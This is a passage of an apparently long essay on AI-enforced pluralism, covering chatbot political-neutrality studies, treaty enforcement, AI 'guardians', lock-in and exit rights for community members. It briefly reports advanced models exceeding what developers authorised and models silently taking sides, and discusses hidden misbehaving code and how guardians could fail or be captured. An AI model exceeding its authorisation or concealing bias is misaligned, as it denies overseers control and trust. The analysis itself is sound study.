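Carlsmith's main example is a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their own money on making paperclips. Liberals don't normally interfere with harmless hobbies, even ones that the neighbours may find wasteful. He then imagines that the sect grows dominant through honest work and fair trade. Everyone else keeps a secure and ample home, but most of the galaxies within reach become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he sees it as closer to a race between two countries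 to settle empty land than to an invasion, and thinks it doesn't justify the force that people may use against invaders.

Carlsmith's general reason for this restraint is that the more differences in values people treat as grounds for force, the more they must accept either constant violence or a world where everyone has the same values. Tolerance also has practical benefits, since free societies attract talent and secure borders save resources that conflict would waste. But he would not extend it to people who torture children or digital minds in their own backyards.

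This defence is more honest than a claim of neutrality, and it survives the objections from Raz and the communitarians, who do not show that a rival arrangement would be better. But pluralists still have to show that theirs is better. If the maximisers ruled, the settlers and traditionalists would lose their homes, while under pluralism the maximisers keep theirs and give up only galaxies they never had. This difference will be decisive for anyone who cares most about whether each person can live a decent life. But people with linear values will think the galaxies matter more than the homes, so pluralists have to offer the maximisers peace or a good trade instead.

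### How even-handed are current models?

Even if everyone accepted the same rules, an AI would have to apply them without favouring one side. Studies of chatbots offer some evidence on whether it would. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to questions from real Reddit posts on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Participants stated their own position on each issue and weren't told which model had written the answer. The researchers count an answer as neutral if both sides approve of it as much as possible and to a similar degree.

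They tested five models with minimal instructions. They also told GPT 5.4 either to argue for one side or to write one paragraph for each side. Approval ranges from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
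| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to be balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

By default, four of the five models gave answers that pleased liberals more. Instructing GPT to be balanced nearly removed its gap, and each side's approval of the balanced answer was on average less than 10 per cent lower than its approval of an answer written for that side. Grok's default answers also pleased both sides almost equally, but on most issues some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Treating two sides equally is therefore not enough, because an answer can do so by disappointing both.

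Some researchers doubt that models really lean liberal. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that many earlier studies forced models to agree or disagree with political statements, which rules out a balanced answer, and reports that the model it examined gave balanced answers to all 84 of its open prompts. That criticism doesn't apply to Stray and colleagues, who collected free-form answers and let people on both sides judge them. An experiment described in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) also suggests a liberal lean. In it, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, and simply asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

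These results are encouraging about how disputes can be presented, but a guardian would have to decide them. It can present both sides of an argument about a dam, but the river will either be dammed or left to flow. On some issues, people objected to hearing the other side at all. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion when the answer included both views, and liberals' fell by 14 per cent on cutting police budgets. The researchers also chose which questions had two legitimate sides, and a group like the traditionalists might not recognise its own position in either.

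*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the guardian's task. The researchers gave five small and medium-sized models two opposed roles of equal authority, such as buyer and seller or conservative and progressive, with no rule for resolving conflicts. Each model answered 20 questions for each of eight pairs of roles, three times under every version of the instructions, and another AI model classified the answers. The models acknowledged a conflict 72 per cent of the time when asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, but declared it in only 22 per cent of their answers while doing the task.

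In 45 per cent of answers the models took one side outright. Across all pairs, the two sides won about equally often, but particular disputes were lopsided. Between buyer and seller, 48 per cent of all answers sided with the buyer and 14 per cent with the seller. Of the answers that looked like compromises, 35 per cent still leaned one way. An AI referee could therefore have an even record overall and still rule for the settlers in nearly every dispute about water.

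Role-play on short English prompts is very different from judging between communities. Larger models may do better, but size alone may not solve the problem. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models the same political scenario with the countries swapped. Two large Qwen3.5 models rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of cases, while no other model did so in more than 2.8 per cent.

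### What evidence could settle

Engineers could also test a guardian by giving it thousands of disputes, swapping the names and creeds of the two sides, and checking whether its rulings change. They could check each kind of dispute separately, so that a bias in disputes over water doesn't cancel out an opposite bias in disputes over schools. If the guardian passed, that would be good evidence that it applies its rules neutrally. Trials could measure how fast closed communities shrink when their members can leave easily, which would replace the assumed rate of a fifth per generation with an observed one.

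No test of this kind can show whether the 100 tracts should start out divided as they are today, divided equally or unowned, because a guardian could apply any of the three with perfect consistency. The groups might all come to accept one baseline for their own reasons, and then the question would no longer matter in practice. If they don't, they could vote on the baseline or bargain over it, but they would need a voting rule or a fallback in case bargaining fails.

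## Whether the arrangement would last

Even if the settlers, the maximisers and the traditionalists agree on a baseline and sign a treaty, a party that becomes strong enough could break it. A community that grows slightly faster than the rest could end up with nearly everything without breaking the treaty. The guardian, which has to be stronger than any of the parties, could also go wrong.

### Holding a strong party to its promise

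Great powers have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi explains how this can prevent a bargain even between rivals who agree about their relative strength. Suppose two countries think the first would win a war 60 per cent of the time, so they consider giving it 60 per cent of the disputed resources. Those resources would make it stronger, and the second country can't be sure that the first won't then demand more.

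Forethought's article on early deals considers five ways in which the United States and China might enforce a promise to share future resources. One is to grow in step, with each power watching the other and retaliating against small violations. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 unit a year, and each power values each year 90 per cent as much as the year before. Cooperating forever is then worth 10 units, so if cheating would end cooperation for good, neither power gains by cheating for a single prize worth less than 10. This works only if each power can see what the other has, both are patient, and neither can win outright in one move, since a power that has won need not fear retaliation.

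The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals worked roughly like this, using satellites and on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Drexler instead wants every power to have a secure defence. Either approach could keep the peace, but moving from one to the other is dangerous, because the first power with a working shield could attack without fearing retaliation. An agreement to grow in step is also harder to verify than a missile treaty, because an improved algorithm is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Forethought worries that a power could secretly build up the technology it needs to break away.

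The powers could instead sign for a limited time, say 20 years, and renegotiate before the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. Forethought suggests that this may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. But no signatory was likely to become strong enough during those 30 years to take Antarctica from all the others. If one power becomes much stronger than the rest during an intelligence explosion, the new terms will favor it. The powers would also know the deadline, so they may race to be stronger when it comes, and the treaty could collapse before it expires.

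AI might make promises more binding. A power could hand control of retaliation to an AI system that would retaliate even when this no longer served a purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system did this crudely for nuclear war, but AI could fit the response to the size of the violation. Each power could also install systems that would damage its own side if it broke the treaty. Either kind of system deters cheating only if the rival can verify that it will do what its owner claims.

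An example from Assadi shows how hard it can be to verify software. The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write code that looks harmless to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. In 2015 the task was to write nuclear inspection software that would pass its tests and then certify fake warheads as real. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass. A stricter programming language might have prevented that trick, but the inner workings of a modern AI system are far harder to read than a short program. Even if a device works as promised, nobody can stop it from firing if it mistakes an accident for an attack.

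The fourth method is for the two powers to enforce the treaty by building a joint guardian, an impartial army under AI systems loyal only to the treaty. Forethought notes that a world police force strong enough to be credible has never been feasible, since capturing it would become "the highest-stakes game in town". It hopes that AI could be tamper-proof and easy to verify because both sides would design it. But each side would have to trust code that its rival helped to write, and the contest shows how that trust could fail.

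Finally, the powers could merge some of their functions until neither could easily do without the other. Members of the European Union gradually combined their trade policies and competition rules, and many adopted a common currency, partly to make war between them less likely. Merging works as long as neither side can quickly replace what it shares. Britain had to rebuild much of its trade administration after leaving the Union in 2020, but a power with advanced AI might rebuild such functions in weeks. Merging would also be a poor fit for the traditionalists, who want to depend on outsiders as little as possible.

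Forethought is unsure whether the arrangement would last but is more hopeful than not, partly because the powers could combine several methods. Combining them would help less if a power can hide what it is building, because secrecy weakens nearly all of them. Most of the methods also assume that each party can hurt the other, which the traditionalists can't do, so they would have to rely on a joint enforcer.

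### Growing past the others

A treaty could fail in its purpose even if nobody broke it. If a community started with 1 per cent of all resources and its holdings grew by 2 per cent a year relative to everyone else's, it would hold half of all resources after about 232 years.

| Years | Community's share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 200 | 35% |
| 300 | 79% |
| 350 | 91% |

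The community would own half of everything after 232 years. With an advantage of a tenth of a per cent a year, this would take about 4,600 years, still less than half of a 10,000-year reflection. No community can grow forever in a finite universe, but the advantage doesn't need to last that long.

The maximisers are the most likely to grow like this, because they reinvest what the settlers spend on living well. Minds that can copy themselves could grow much faster still. The settlers might not object, since they would keep all their planets. But a community with 91 per cent of resources would be hard to resist if it decided to abandon the treaty. Other communities might try to keep pace by sacrificing the leisure or worship that made their way of life worth preserving.

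Assadi calls the result of such pressures an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future needn't be bad. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied isn't an evolutionary future, because people chose it. Assadi's main example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer.

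This seems inconsistent with modern life, where countries keep many costly practices, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than dirtier fuels. Assadi replies that countries can keep them because people today are far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes too fast for the most competitive institutions to displace the others. If growth and invention eventually slow down, selection will have time to eliminate such practices.

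Assadi describes three conditions that could let humanity choose its future instead:

- **A world government** could ban practices that people dislike but that competition rewards.
- **Strong coordination** could achieve the same without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves.
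- **A strong advantage for defence** would let communities ignore their competitors. Before ships could reach them, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands had no need to keep up with farmers on the mainland.

If all three conditions are absent, Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future. The probability of such a future is then at least the probability that all three conditions fail. Someone who gives each condition an even chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the risk at 12.5 per cent or more.

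A guardian with a monopoly on force is a world government by this definition, but an archipelago's guardian isn't allowed to use that force to stop peaceful growth. It mainly gives defence the advantage by keeping every border secure, which protects the traditionalists much as the sea has protected the Andaman Islanders. It doesn't control what happens outside those borders, so unclaimed galaxies would go to whoever expands fastest.

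Even this protection depends on the guardian staying strong enough. If it receives 5 per cent of everyone's resources, it starts about five times as large as the fast-growing community. After 350 years, the community is 17 times as large as the guardian. Unless defence takes very few resources, the guardian must then tax more heavily or limit the community's growth.

### Can goodness compete?

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values would survive long competition even if everyone had AI that faithfully served their aims. He separates two problems that people often confuse. One is a wasteful race, in which everyone loses. The maximisers and the shrine-builders, for example, might burn up many of the galaxies they want in order to reach the rest first. Both would prefer to go slower, so a treaty both could trust would solve this problem.

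The harder problem arises when some values have a built-in advantage. Many writers assume that people with good values can copy any strategy that works for their rivals, then use the resources they gain for better ends. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust-like" agent that values growth and consumption for their own sake. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. The maximisers can't copy this strategy without destroying the galaxies they want to fill with happy minds. They can't negotiate a slower pace either, because the locust has no other use for the galaxies.

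Good values could put people at a disadvantage in other ways. Decent people may refuse to lie or exploit others, may need to protect frail human bodies, and may stop to reflect while a rival keeps going.

How much this matters depends on whether defence is easier than attack in space. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that it is, and concludes that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare. The commenter also mentions a danger that strong borders wouldn't remove. If someone with few resources could trigger vacuum decay, a physical process that might destroy everything, the guardian would have to watch everyone everywhere.

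A world of locusts might not be worthless. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and Carlsmith thinks it an open question whether such minds would also be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least from locust-like values. But the controls also frighten him, since they might include bans on creating certain kinds of mind, or limits on reproduction, technology and settlement. He compares them to Cronus eating his children so that they couldn't overthrow him, and warns that they could produce tyranny or stagnation.

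### A cap on growth takes sides

To hold the fast-growing community at 1 per cent, the guardian would have to take just under 2 per cent of its wealth every year. The levy is small, but unlike a ban on invasion, which protects what other people have, it takes what the community has made for itself or found unclaimed. Its supporters must believe that a universe divided among many ways of life is better than one that the hardest savers gradually fill. That is a judgement about which outcomes are good, which a procedural objective was supposed to avoid.

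A supporter could argue more neutrally that no community should become strong enough to defeat the guardian. This seems a good reason for some limit, but it would justify a much higher one than 1 per cent. The effects would still be uneven, and whoever chose which kind of growth to limit would be deciding which communities had to change. A limit on territory would burden the maximisers but not the settlers, while a limit on population could burden the traditionalists if they have large families.

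The guardian could restrict only locusts, but it would then have to judge motives. Carlsmith thought his paperclip sect's honest rise to dominance didn't justify using force against it. An outside observer could see the same 2 per cent advantage in the sect and in a patient community of locusts for centuries.

### When the guardian fails

Every task added to the guardian's mandate increases the harm its mistakes can do. If its only job is to stop invasions, a faulty guardian might let one happen or block a harmless convoy. If it also polices growth, motives and dangerous physics, it needs access to every home and laboratory, and a fault or a takeover could affect everyone at once. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide tyranny could be unusually stable, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind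 a rival.

Present AI systems are not reliable enough to guard the arrangement. In 2026, some of the most advanced models still exceeded what their developers had authorised, including during tests. Later systems may do better, but a guardian must stay within its mandate for centuries, even when powerful people want it to do otherwise.

Several guardians could check one another. To estimate how much this would help, we can assume that in any century each guardian has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving force and the same chance of wrongly refusing it, and that the guardians fail independently.

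| Arrangement | Force used wrongly | Needed force blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One guardian | 5% | 5% |
| Five guardians, three must agree | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Five guardians, all must agree | Less than 0.0001% | 23% |

Requiring a majority is clearly the best of these if the failures are independent. But an additional 2 per cent chance each century of a flaw that affects all five at once would raise the chance that a majority wrongly approves force from 0.1 to about 2.1 per cent. Over 10,000 years, even if someone repairs every failed system at the end of each century, a single guardian is almost certain to use force wrongly at least once. Five independent guardians have an 11 per cent chance of doing so, and five that also risk the shared flaw have an 88 per cent chance.

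The guardians would also be subject to selection. If each draws its resources from its own region, the one that taxes the fast-growing community will eventually be far stronger than the other four, whatever the voting rule. The founders could pay all five from a common fund, but then whoever controls the fund has power over all of them. Dividing the guardian into five still seems worthwhile, because it gives people time to notice a failure and respond, but they would also need some way to change the rules when they turn out to be wrong.

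### Changing the rules

If people can amend a framework, they can also dismantle it. With votes proportional to resources, the fast-growing community of maximisers could, after 267 years, rewrite a treaty that takes a two-thirds majority to amend. Raising the requirement to nine-tenths would delay this by only 76 years. Giving each community one vote avoids the problem until the maximisers split into a thousand small communities. Requiring everyone's consent protects the traditionalists, but it also lets any single community block the correction of a mistake forever.

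The other extreme is to allow no amendments. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would affect its principles of human dignity and democracy. Until 1808, the United States Constitution barred amendments that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people, so a clause of this kind can protect a grave wrong as well as a right. Both rules depended on later judges, officials and soldiers being willing to uphold them. Brookings (2016) points out that no such commitment can bind permanently in a democracy. Congress could, for example, take back control of the Federal Reserve even a century after making it independent.

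AI could remove this escape. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. The power would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give that system authority over all military and police machines. Copies in many places would protect the system from destruction. Whenever its successors had learned something new, the original could check that their goals hadn't changed, as if Americans could still ask James Madison what he had meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the other's machines.

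This is *lock-in*, an arrangement that later people can no longer change. It would solve the problem of defection, but if the founders had misunderstood what digital minds are owed, the guardian would enforce their mistake without exception. Lock-in could also happen without anyone planning it from the start. Forethought describes leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, use those years to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40. If defence is easy in space, the first division of star systems could also last indefinitely, even without a constitution.

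The usual compromise is a sunset rule, under which an arrangement expires unless people renew it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new institutions of global governance explicitly temporary. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, is an encouraging precedent. It began in 1964 under interim agreements, which reassured countries that feared American control, and permanent agreements replaced them nine years later.

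A rule with a sunset clause may still become permanent. The JOLT Digest, from Harvard's journal of law and technology, notes that legislators may win over opponents by promising to review a law later, but the politics can then shift and the temporary law can become permanent. The same could happen if a guardian controls the information people use in the review. But a rule that really might expire is worth less to those who make sacrifices for it. A post from Bar-Ilan University observes that people may not support costly long-term policies if they expect later generations to abandon them. The maximisers, for example, would be unlikely to give up a war they might win for 20 years of protection.

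If the guardian simply shuts down when a renewal vote fails, the strongest community gains by voting against renewal, and everyone else must offer concessions to win its consent. It would be safer to keep a small core of rules that don't expire, such as a ban on conquest and a right to leave. The guardian's more intrusive powers, including any cap on growth, would lapse unless people renewed them. The framework could still let a large majority change the core in two votes held a generation apart, so that no single crisis or brief advantage could overturn it.

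The groups would still have to agree on what belongs in the core. The traditionalists would want it to include their valley's border but not the right to leave, while a daughter who hoped to live among the settlers would want the opposite.

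## Dissenters inside communities and groups that reject the framework

The daughter who hopes to live among the settlers is the easiest dissenter for an archipelago to help, because she knows she wants to leave and where she would go. Her mother may be unhappy with the valley's rules but never have thought of leaving. People like her, who disagree with their community's rules or do badly under them, are an *internal minority*. Her younger children never chose to live in the valley. Other people want to move, but no community will admit them. Some groups reject the framework itself, either because they believe their creed binds everyone or because they can't tolerate what other communities do.

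### Is a bare right to leave enough?

Kukathas would not interfere with communities as long as their members are free to leave. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?*, Kukathas (1992) denies that groups have rights as groups and argues that a community's authority comes from members who go along with it. He says their freedom to leave is substantial only if a wider society is open to them, but he doesn't require that leaving be easy. In a later essay, he accepts that such communities might leave children illiterate, arrange marriages and refuse ordinary medical care, but he thinks it is more dangerous to give one authority the power to correct them all.

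The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought this left women under the power of the men who run their communities. In *Multiculturalismo e femminismo*, the Italian translation of her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, she argues that defenders of group rights overlook differences of power within a group. Powerful men usually define the group's beliefs and interests, and its rules often concern marriage, divorce and inheritance, which affect women's lives more than men's. One of her examples is the elderly leader of a small community of Orthodox Jews in Yemen, who explained that if the community went to Israel, the men would lose their hold on their daughters, wives and sisters.

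In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin argued that the women who would gain most from leaving their group are often the least able to leave, because many girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry young and learn that a good woman obeys.

Kukathas's case for leaving communities alone depends on their members' acquiescence, which justifies much less if a woman never had an alternative she could take seriously. This is true even if, as Kukathas can reply, a right to leave is still a right when it is hard to use.

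Okin seems to be right about this, but a central authority wouldn't necessarily do better. She describes how France tacitly let immigrants bring in more than one wife during the 1980s, until an estimated 200,000 families in Paris were polygamous. The government then decided to recognise only one wife and treat the other marriages as void, which left the other wives and their children in an uncertain position. When journalists finally interviewed the wives, the women said they had found polygamy barely bearable in Africa and unbearable in crowded French flats, which the government could have learned years earlier by asking them.

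*Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) criticises the choice between exit and intervention for a similar reason. A woman may not want to lose her family or see her relatives in prison, which could add to her financial and emotional distress. A guardian could talk to her privately and offer her money, a mediator or a second home nearby.

### What makes exit real

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry, another political theorist, distinguished three kinds of loss that people can face when they leave a community. Some are intrinsic to leaving, as when a woman who leaves a church loses her membership. Some come from other people using their own freedom, as when her old friends stop visiting. A community has no right to impose the third kind, such as the loss of her job or house, and the law can forbid it or compensate her.

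A guardian could pay compensation easily, but exit takes more than money.

| What a person needs | What a guardian could supply | What would change the community |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Transport, a home and an income | Taking her share out of common property |
| Knowledge | Private, truthful answers to anyone who asks | Teaching children who haven't asked |
| Somewhere to go | A capital that admits everyone | Making closed communities take in strangers |
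| The ability to imagine leaving | Contact with people who have left, and trial visits elsewhere | An upbringing that doesn't treat leaving as a sin |

The last need is the hardest to meet. The mother may have a free ticket and a house waiting for her and still believe that leaving would damn her. To change that belief, the guardian would have to change what the valley teaches, but the traditionalists founded the valley to teach it. A right to come back within a year would make trying another life less frightening. But the residents would then have to readmit someone they regarded as a deserter, whose stories might unsettle them.

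### Wisconsin v. Yoder

A child's upbringing affects what she will later be able to imagine. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court had to decide how far parents may control it. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after eighth grade, and a county court fined each father $5. The fathers believed high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's.

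The Court ruled for the fathers. It found that compulsory high school would gravely endanger the Amish religion, while one or two more years of schooling would do little to make the children better citizens or more able to support themselves. The Amish accepted eight years of school, had a three-century history and had shown that their own practical training worked, and Chief Justice Burger thought few other groups could show as much. People who rejected modern life for secular reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, could not claim the exemption.

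The Court did not decide what should happen if a child wanted to go to high school against her parents' wishes. Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the Court had to decide this. Only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she said that her religion was her only reason for not attending. Douglas therefore agreed with the judgment about her father, but he wanted a court to hear from the other two children before ruling on their fathers, because a child might hope to be a pianist or an astronaut.

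Some of the Court's reasons would fail in a community under a guardian. The Court expected that people who left the Amish would find work because they were reliable and had practical skills. If machines do the work, neither farming skills nor a high school education will earn anyone a living. Someone with a guaranteed income wouldn't need a job, but she would still need enough education to handle her own affairs and judge what strangers told her. The Court's emphasis on a long record would also favour old communities. The traditionalists might keep their exemption while a new secular commune with identical rules was refused one, which is hard to defend in a framework that isn't supposed to rank ways of life.

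The case also includes evidence about how many departures a closed community can survive. Douglas cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30 per cent of its members, and reports of losses up to 50 per cent elsewhere. Yet an expert witness testified that the total number of Old Order Amish had gradually increased over 50 years. If 30 per cent of every generation left, couples would need to average just under three children to keep numbers steady, and if 50 per cent left, they would need four. So large families can make up for heavy losses, though more people might leave if a guardian made leaving easy.

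### Who teaches the children?

A guardian could do what Douglas wanted and interview every child in private. But a girl who hears each year that she may leave will learn that leaving is ordinary, when she might otherwise have learned that it is unthinkable. The Court saw part of this problem when it objected that two more years of compulsory schooling would go a long way towards determining a child's religious future, but keeping the child at home could do the same.

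Alexander's answer is to have UniGov send a teacher to every child. He worries that an abused child may be too young to know that escape is possible, or may feel that leaving would betray her family. The lesson therefore also includes a basic "non-brainwashed view of the world" and directions to an official who can help her leave. He admits this is not a perfect solution.

*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* asks who would teach and who would decide the curriculum. The traditionalists would ask the same questions. They believe that an account of the world that leaves out God is false, so they would see a government that requires their children to learn it as the one brainwashing them.

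A shorter lesson would be easier to defend. It could tell children only that other communities exist, that they may move to one when they reach a certain age, and how to ask for help. Under a compromise in Pennsylvania, Amish teenagers spent three hours a week at a vocational school with an Amish teacher and kept a journal of their work at home. (Wisconsin's school superintendent rejected a similar plan because it was not equivalent to ordinary schooling.) A teacher from the valley could likewise give the lesson, and the guardian could check that the children had learned the facts. The teacher might present the facts with contempt, but the children would at least know where to go.

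### Hofer v. Hofer

An adult who leaves his community, or is expelled from it, may own nothing. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two men sued the Hutterite colony in Manitoba that had expelled them after they converted to another church. Hutterites hold property in common, and the men wanted a share of what they had helped to build. The Supreme Court of Canada refused, and the majority described the colony as "merely an arm of the church". The Federal Court of Appeal repeated that phrase in *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), a tax case in which it held that colony members owed tax on the subsistence they received but not on a share of the colony's profits.

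Justice Pigeon, dissenting in *Hofer*, argued that religious freedom includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that churches may not make rules that deprive their members of it. People who have spent their whole lives in a colony may lose that freedom if they would have to leave with nothing.

A guardian could help people who leave the colony without breaking it up. Suppose 100 Hutterites own land and machines worth $10 million. If 30 of them left with equal shares, the colony would have to find $3 million, perhaps by selling fields. If a common fund instead gave each person who left a home and an income, the colony could keep its land. The men in *Hofer* would still have lost the farm they worked on, but they could have started again.

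One way to keep communities competing for members is to give each person a share of resources that they can't give away. This would suit Hutterites less well, because they want to renounce private property and the rule would prevent them from doing so completely. The guardian could let the colony spend each member's income while he stayed and return control of it to him when he left. Strict Hutterites might still object that a man who can always reclaim his share hasn't really given it up.

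It can also be unclear whether someone has left voluntarily. In a 1992 case about another colony, the Supreme Court of Canada described the Hutterite belief that a member who refuses to accept his punishment has removed himself from the church. The colony asked the courts to make several members leave, but the Court found that the colony had not given them proper notice. A guardian could likewise require notice and a hearing without deciding whether the colony's theology was right.

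### People whom no community will admit

Someone who loses his place in one community may find that the others don't want him either. Alexander's capital would have to take him, but it would be his only option, so he would hardly have chosen its rules. Since he can't threaten to leave, he has a particularly strong claim to a vote there, which Alexander's scheme doesn't give him.

If communities exclude a man because he is violent, the people of the capital need protection from him too. The guardian might have to isolate him. Free association can't resolve such a case, so the framework needs ordinary criminal law, with trials, limits on punishment and a way to appeal.

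### Groups that reject the framework

Suppose a church believes that everyone outside it will be damned and that it must convert them by force if persuasion fails. Or suppose some settlers can't live in peace while another community torments animals. Both groups object to what the framework allows other people to do, not to the quality of their own island.

The guardian could *contain* the church by letting it govern its own members and stopping it from attacking anyone else. Rawls thought liberal societies would always have to contain some doctrines that reject basic freedoms. To justify containment to the church, the guardian might borrow John Locke's argument that force can't produce sincere belief. That argument would persuade believers who value only sincere faith, but others may answer that the grandchildren of people who converted under threat can be sincere.

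A power to contain dangerous groups can also be used against unpopular ones. Alberta once required new Hutterite colonies to be at least forty miles from other colonies and to get a board's permission before buying land. The official reason was that other farmers couldn't compete with the colonies for land. As History of Rights recounts, the courts refused to recognise that this violated the Hutterites' rights. The traditionalists might face similar restrictions if their families were large and their neighbours wanted the next valley.

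The guardian could also *bargain*. The church might renounce force in return for the right to send missionaries to every community willing to receive them. If the church would probably lose a war, this deal could save more souls by its own reckoning. The settlers could pay the other community to treat its animals better, although payment might encourage someone else to start being cruel. Bargaining fails when people think it is wrong to bargain over the matter, as many would if the victims were children.

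A third response is to *grant territory without exit*. The church would get a world of its own, and the guardian would not help anyone leave it. This might satisfy a church that only wants to keep its members, but not one that thinks it must convert everybody. It would also be very unfair to people born there, because the founders have the authority to give up their own right to leave but not their grandchildren's.

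A less drastic arrangement could draw on Amish practice. The Amish baptise people in late adolescence, when they voluntarily take on the obligations of the church. A community with a similar doctrine could accept one free chance to leave before the vow, because it regards a forced vow as worthless. This would help a 17-year-old who has doubts, but not someone who loses her faith at 40.

If none of this works, the guardian must *overrule* the group by force. It may be unable to give the believers a reason they would accept, since they think eternal souls are at stake, but it can still justify itself to the people they would have coerced. Containment and bargaining seem better places to start, because the guardian can reverse them if it has misjudged the group.

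### When the guardian may enter

A community may accept every rule about borders and exit and still do terrible things to its members. Each of the four thresholds for intervention in the table requires the guardian to make a moral judgement.

| Threshold | What the guardian would stop | What it would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Treatment that people refuse, and attempts to stop them from leaving | Whether an upbringing can make consent invalid |
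| Death | Killing, and perhaps preventable deaths | Whether letting someone die is as bad as killing |
| Suffering | Torture and severe neglect | Whether some suffering serves a good purpose |
| Harm to other beings | Cruelty to animals or digital minds | Which beings matter, and how much |

Consent is the test closest to what Kukathas wants, and it looks purely procedural. But Chambers argues in *Sex, Culture, and Justice* that when society shapes people's choices in ways that disadvantage them, the state may be justified in intervening even if they consent. To apply her argument, the guardian would have to decide which choices are bad for people.

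Outsiders can easily misread a minority community's practices. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarf only as a sign of subordination. Parekh also rejects the idea, which he finds in Okin, that minority communities should generally reform themselves before they receive group rights. One of his reasons is that nobody can measure gender inequality beyond a certain point. The headscarf example is a good reason to ask the girls what they think, but answers that an AI had persuaded them to give would count for less.

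Even a rule against killing, which seems safer because almost everyone condemns murder, would be hard to apply if a guardian's medicine could prevent nearly all deaths. If the guardian had to prevent every death it could, it would force rejuvenation on traditionalists who thought it right to grow old and die. If it stopped only deliberate killing, it would respect their choice but might also let a child die because her parents refused a simple cure. It could treat adults and children differently, but it would then need to decide when a child is old enough to refuse.

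A threshold based on suffering would cover torture that doesn't kill. It might also cover shunning, a Hutterite punishment that can range from eating alone to complete avoidance by the community. Hutterites see accepting the punishment as a way to be reconciled. A guardian would probably be right to allow shunning and forbid beatings, but it couldn't justify the distinction by the amount of pain alone, since years of isolation may hurt more than a beating.

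An exit right doesn't help animals or many digital minds. A hen can't ask for asylum, and a digital mind can't leave if its owner controls the computer it runs on. To protect them, the guardian must first decide which beings count morally. Protecting hens may require it to change how the traditionalists farm, but leaving hens unprotected sides with the traditionalists against the settlers who think hens matter.

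When the victims are adults who can speak freely, the guardian can leave much of the judgement to them by intervening only when they ask for help. It would still need authority to act without a request when the victim is a young child, an animal or a mind that someone has designed never to complain. Whoever writes those exceptions will have to specify what is bad for beings that can't report it themselves.

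## Choosing a community under superhuman persuasion

A guardian that waits for adults to ask for help treats their silence as acceptance of how they live. An archipelago of voluntary communities relies on choice even more heavily. Nobody has to show that the traditionalists' valley is a good place to live, as long as the adults in it chose it or chose to stay. But if an AI system can lead people to almost any choice, their choice does much less to justify the valley's way of life.

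### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

To *persuade* someone is to offer her considerations that she can weigh for herself. To *coerce* her is to make the consequences of refusing so bad, usually by threatening her, that she has no reasonable alternative. To *manipulate* her is to interfere with how she decides, without threatening her. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what counts as interference. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it bypasses a person's capacity to reflect. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online platforms, instead define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses.

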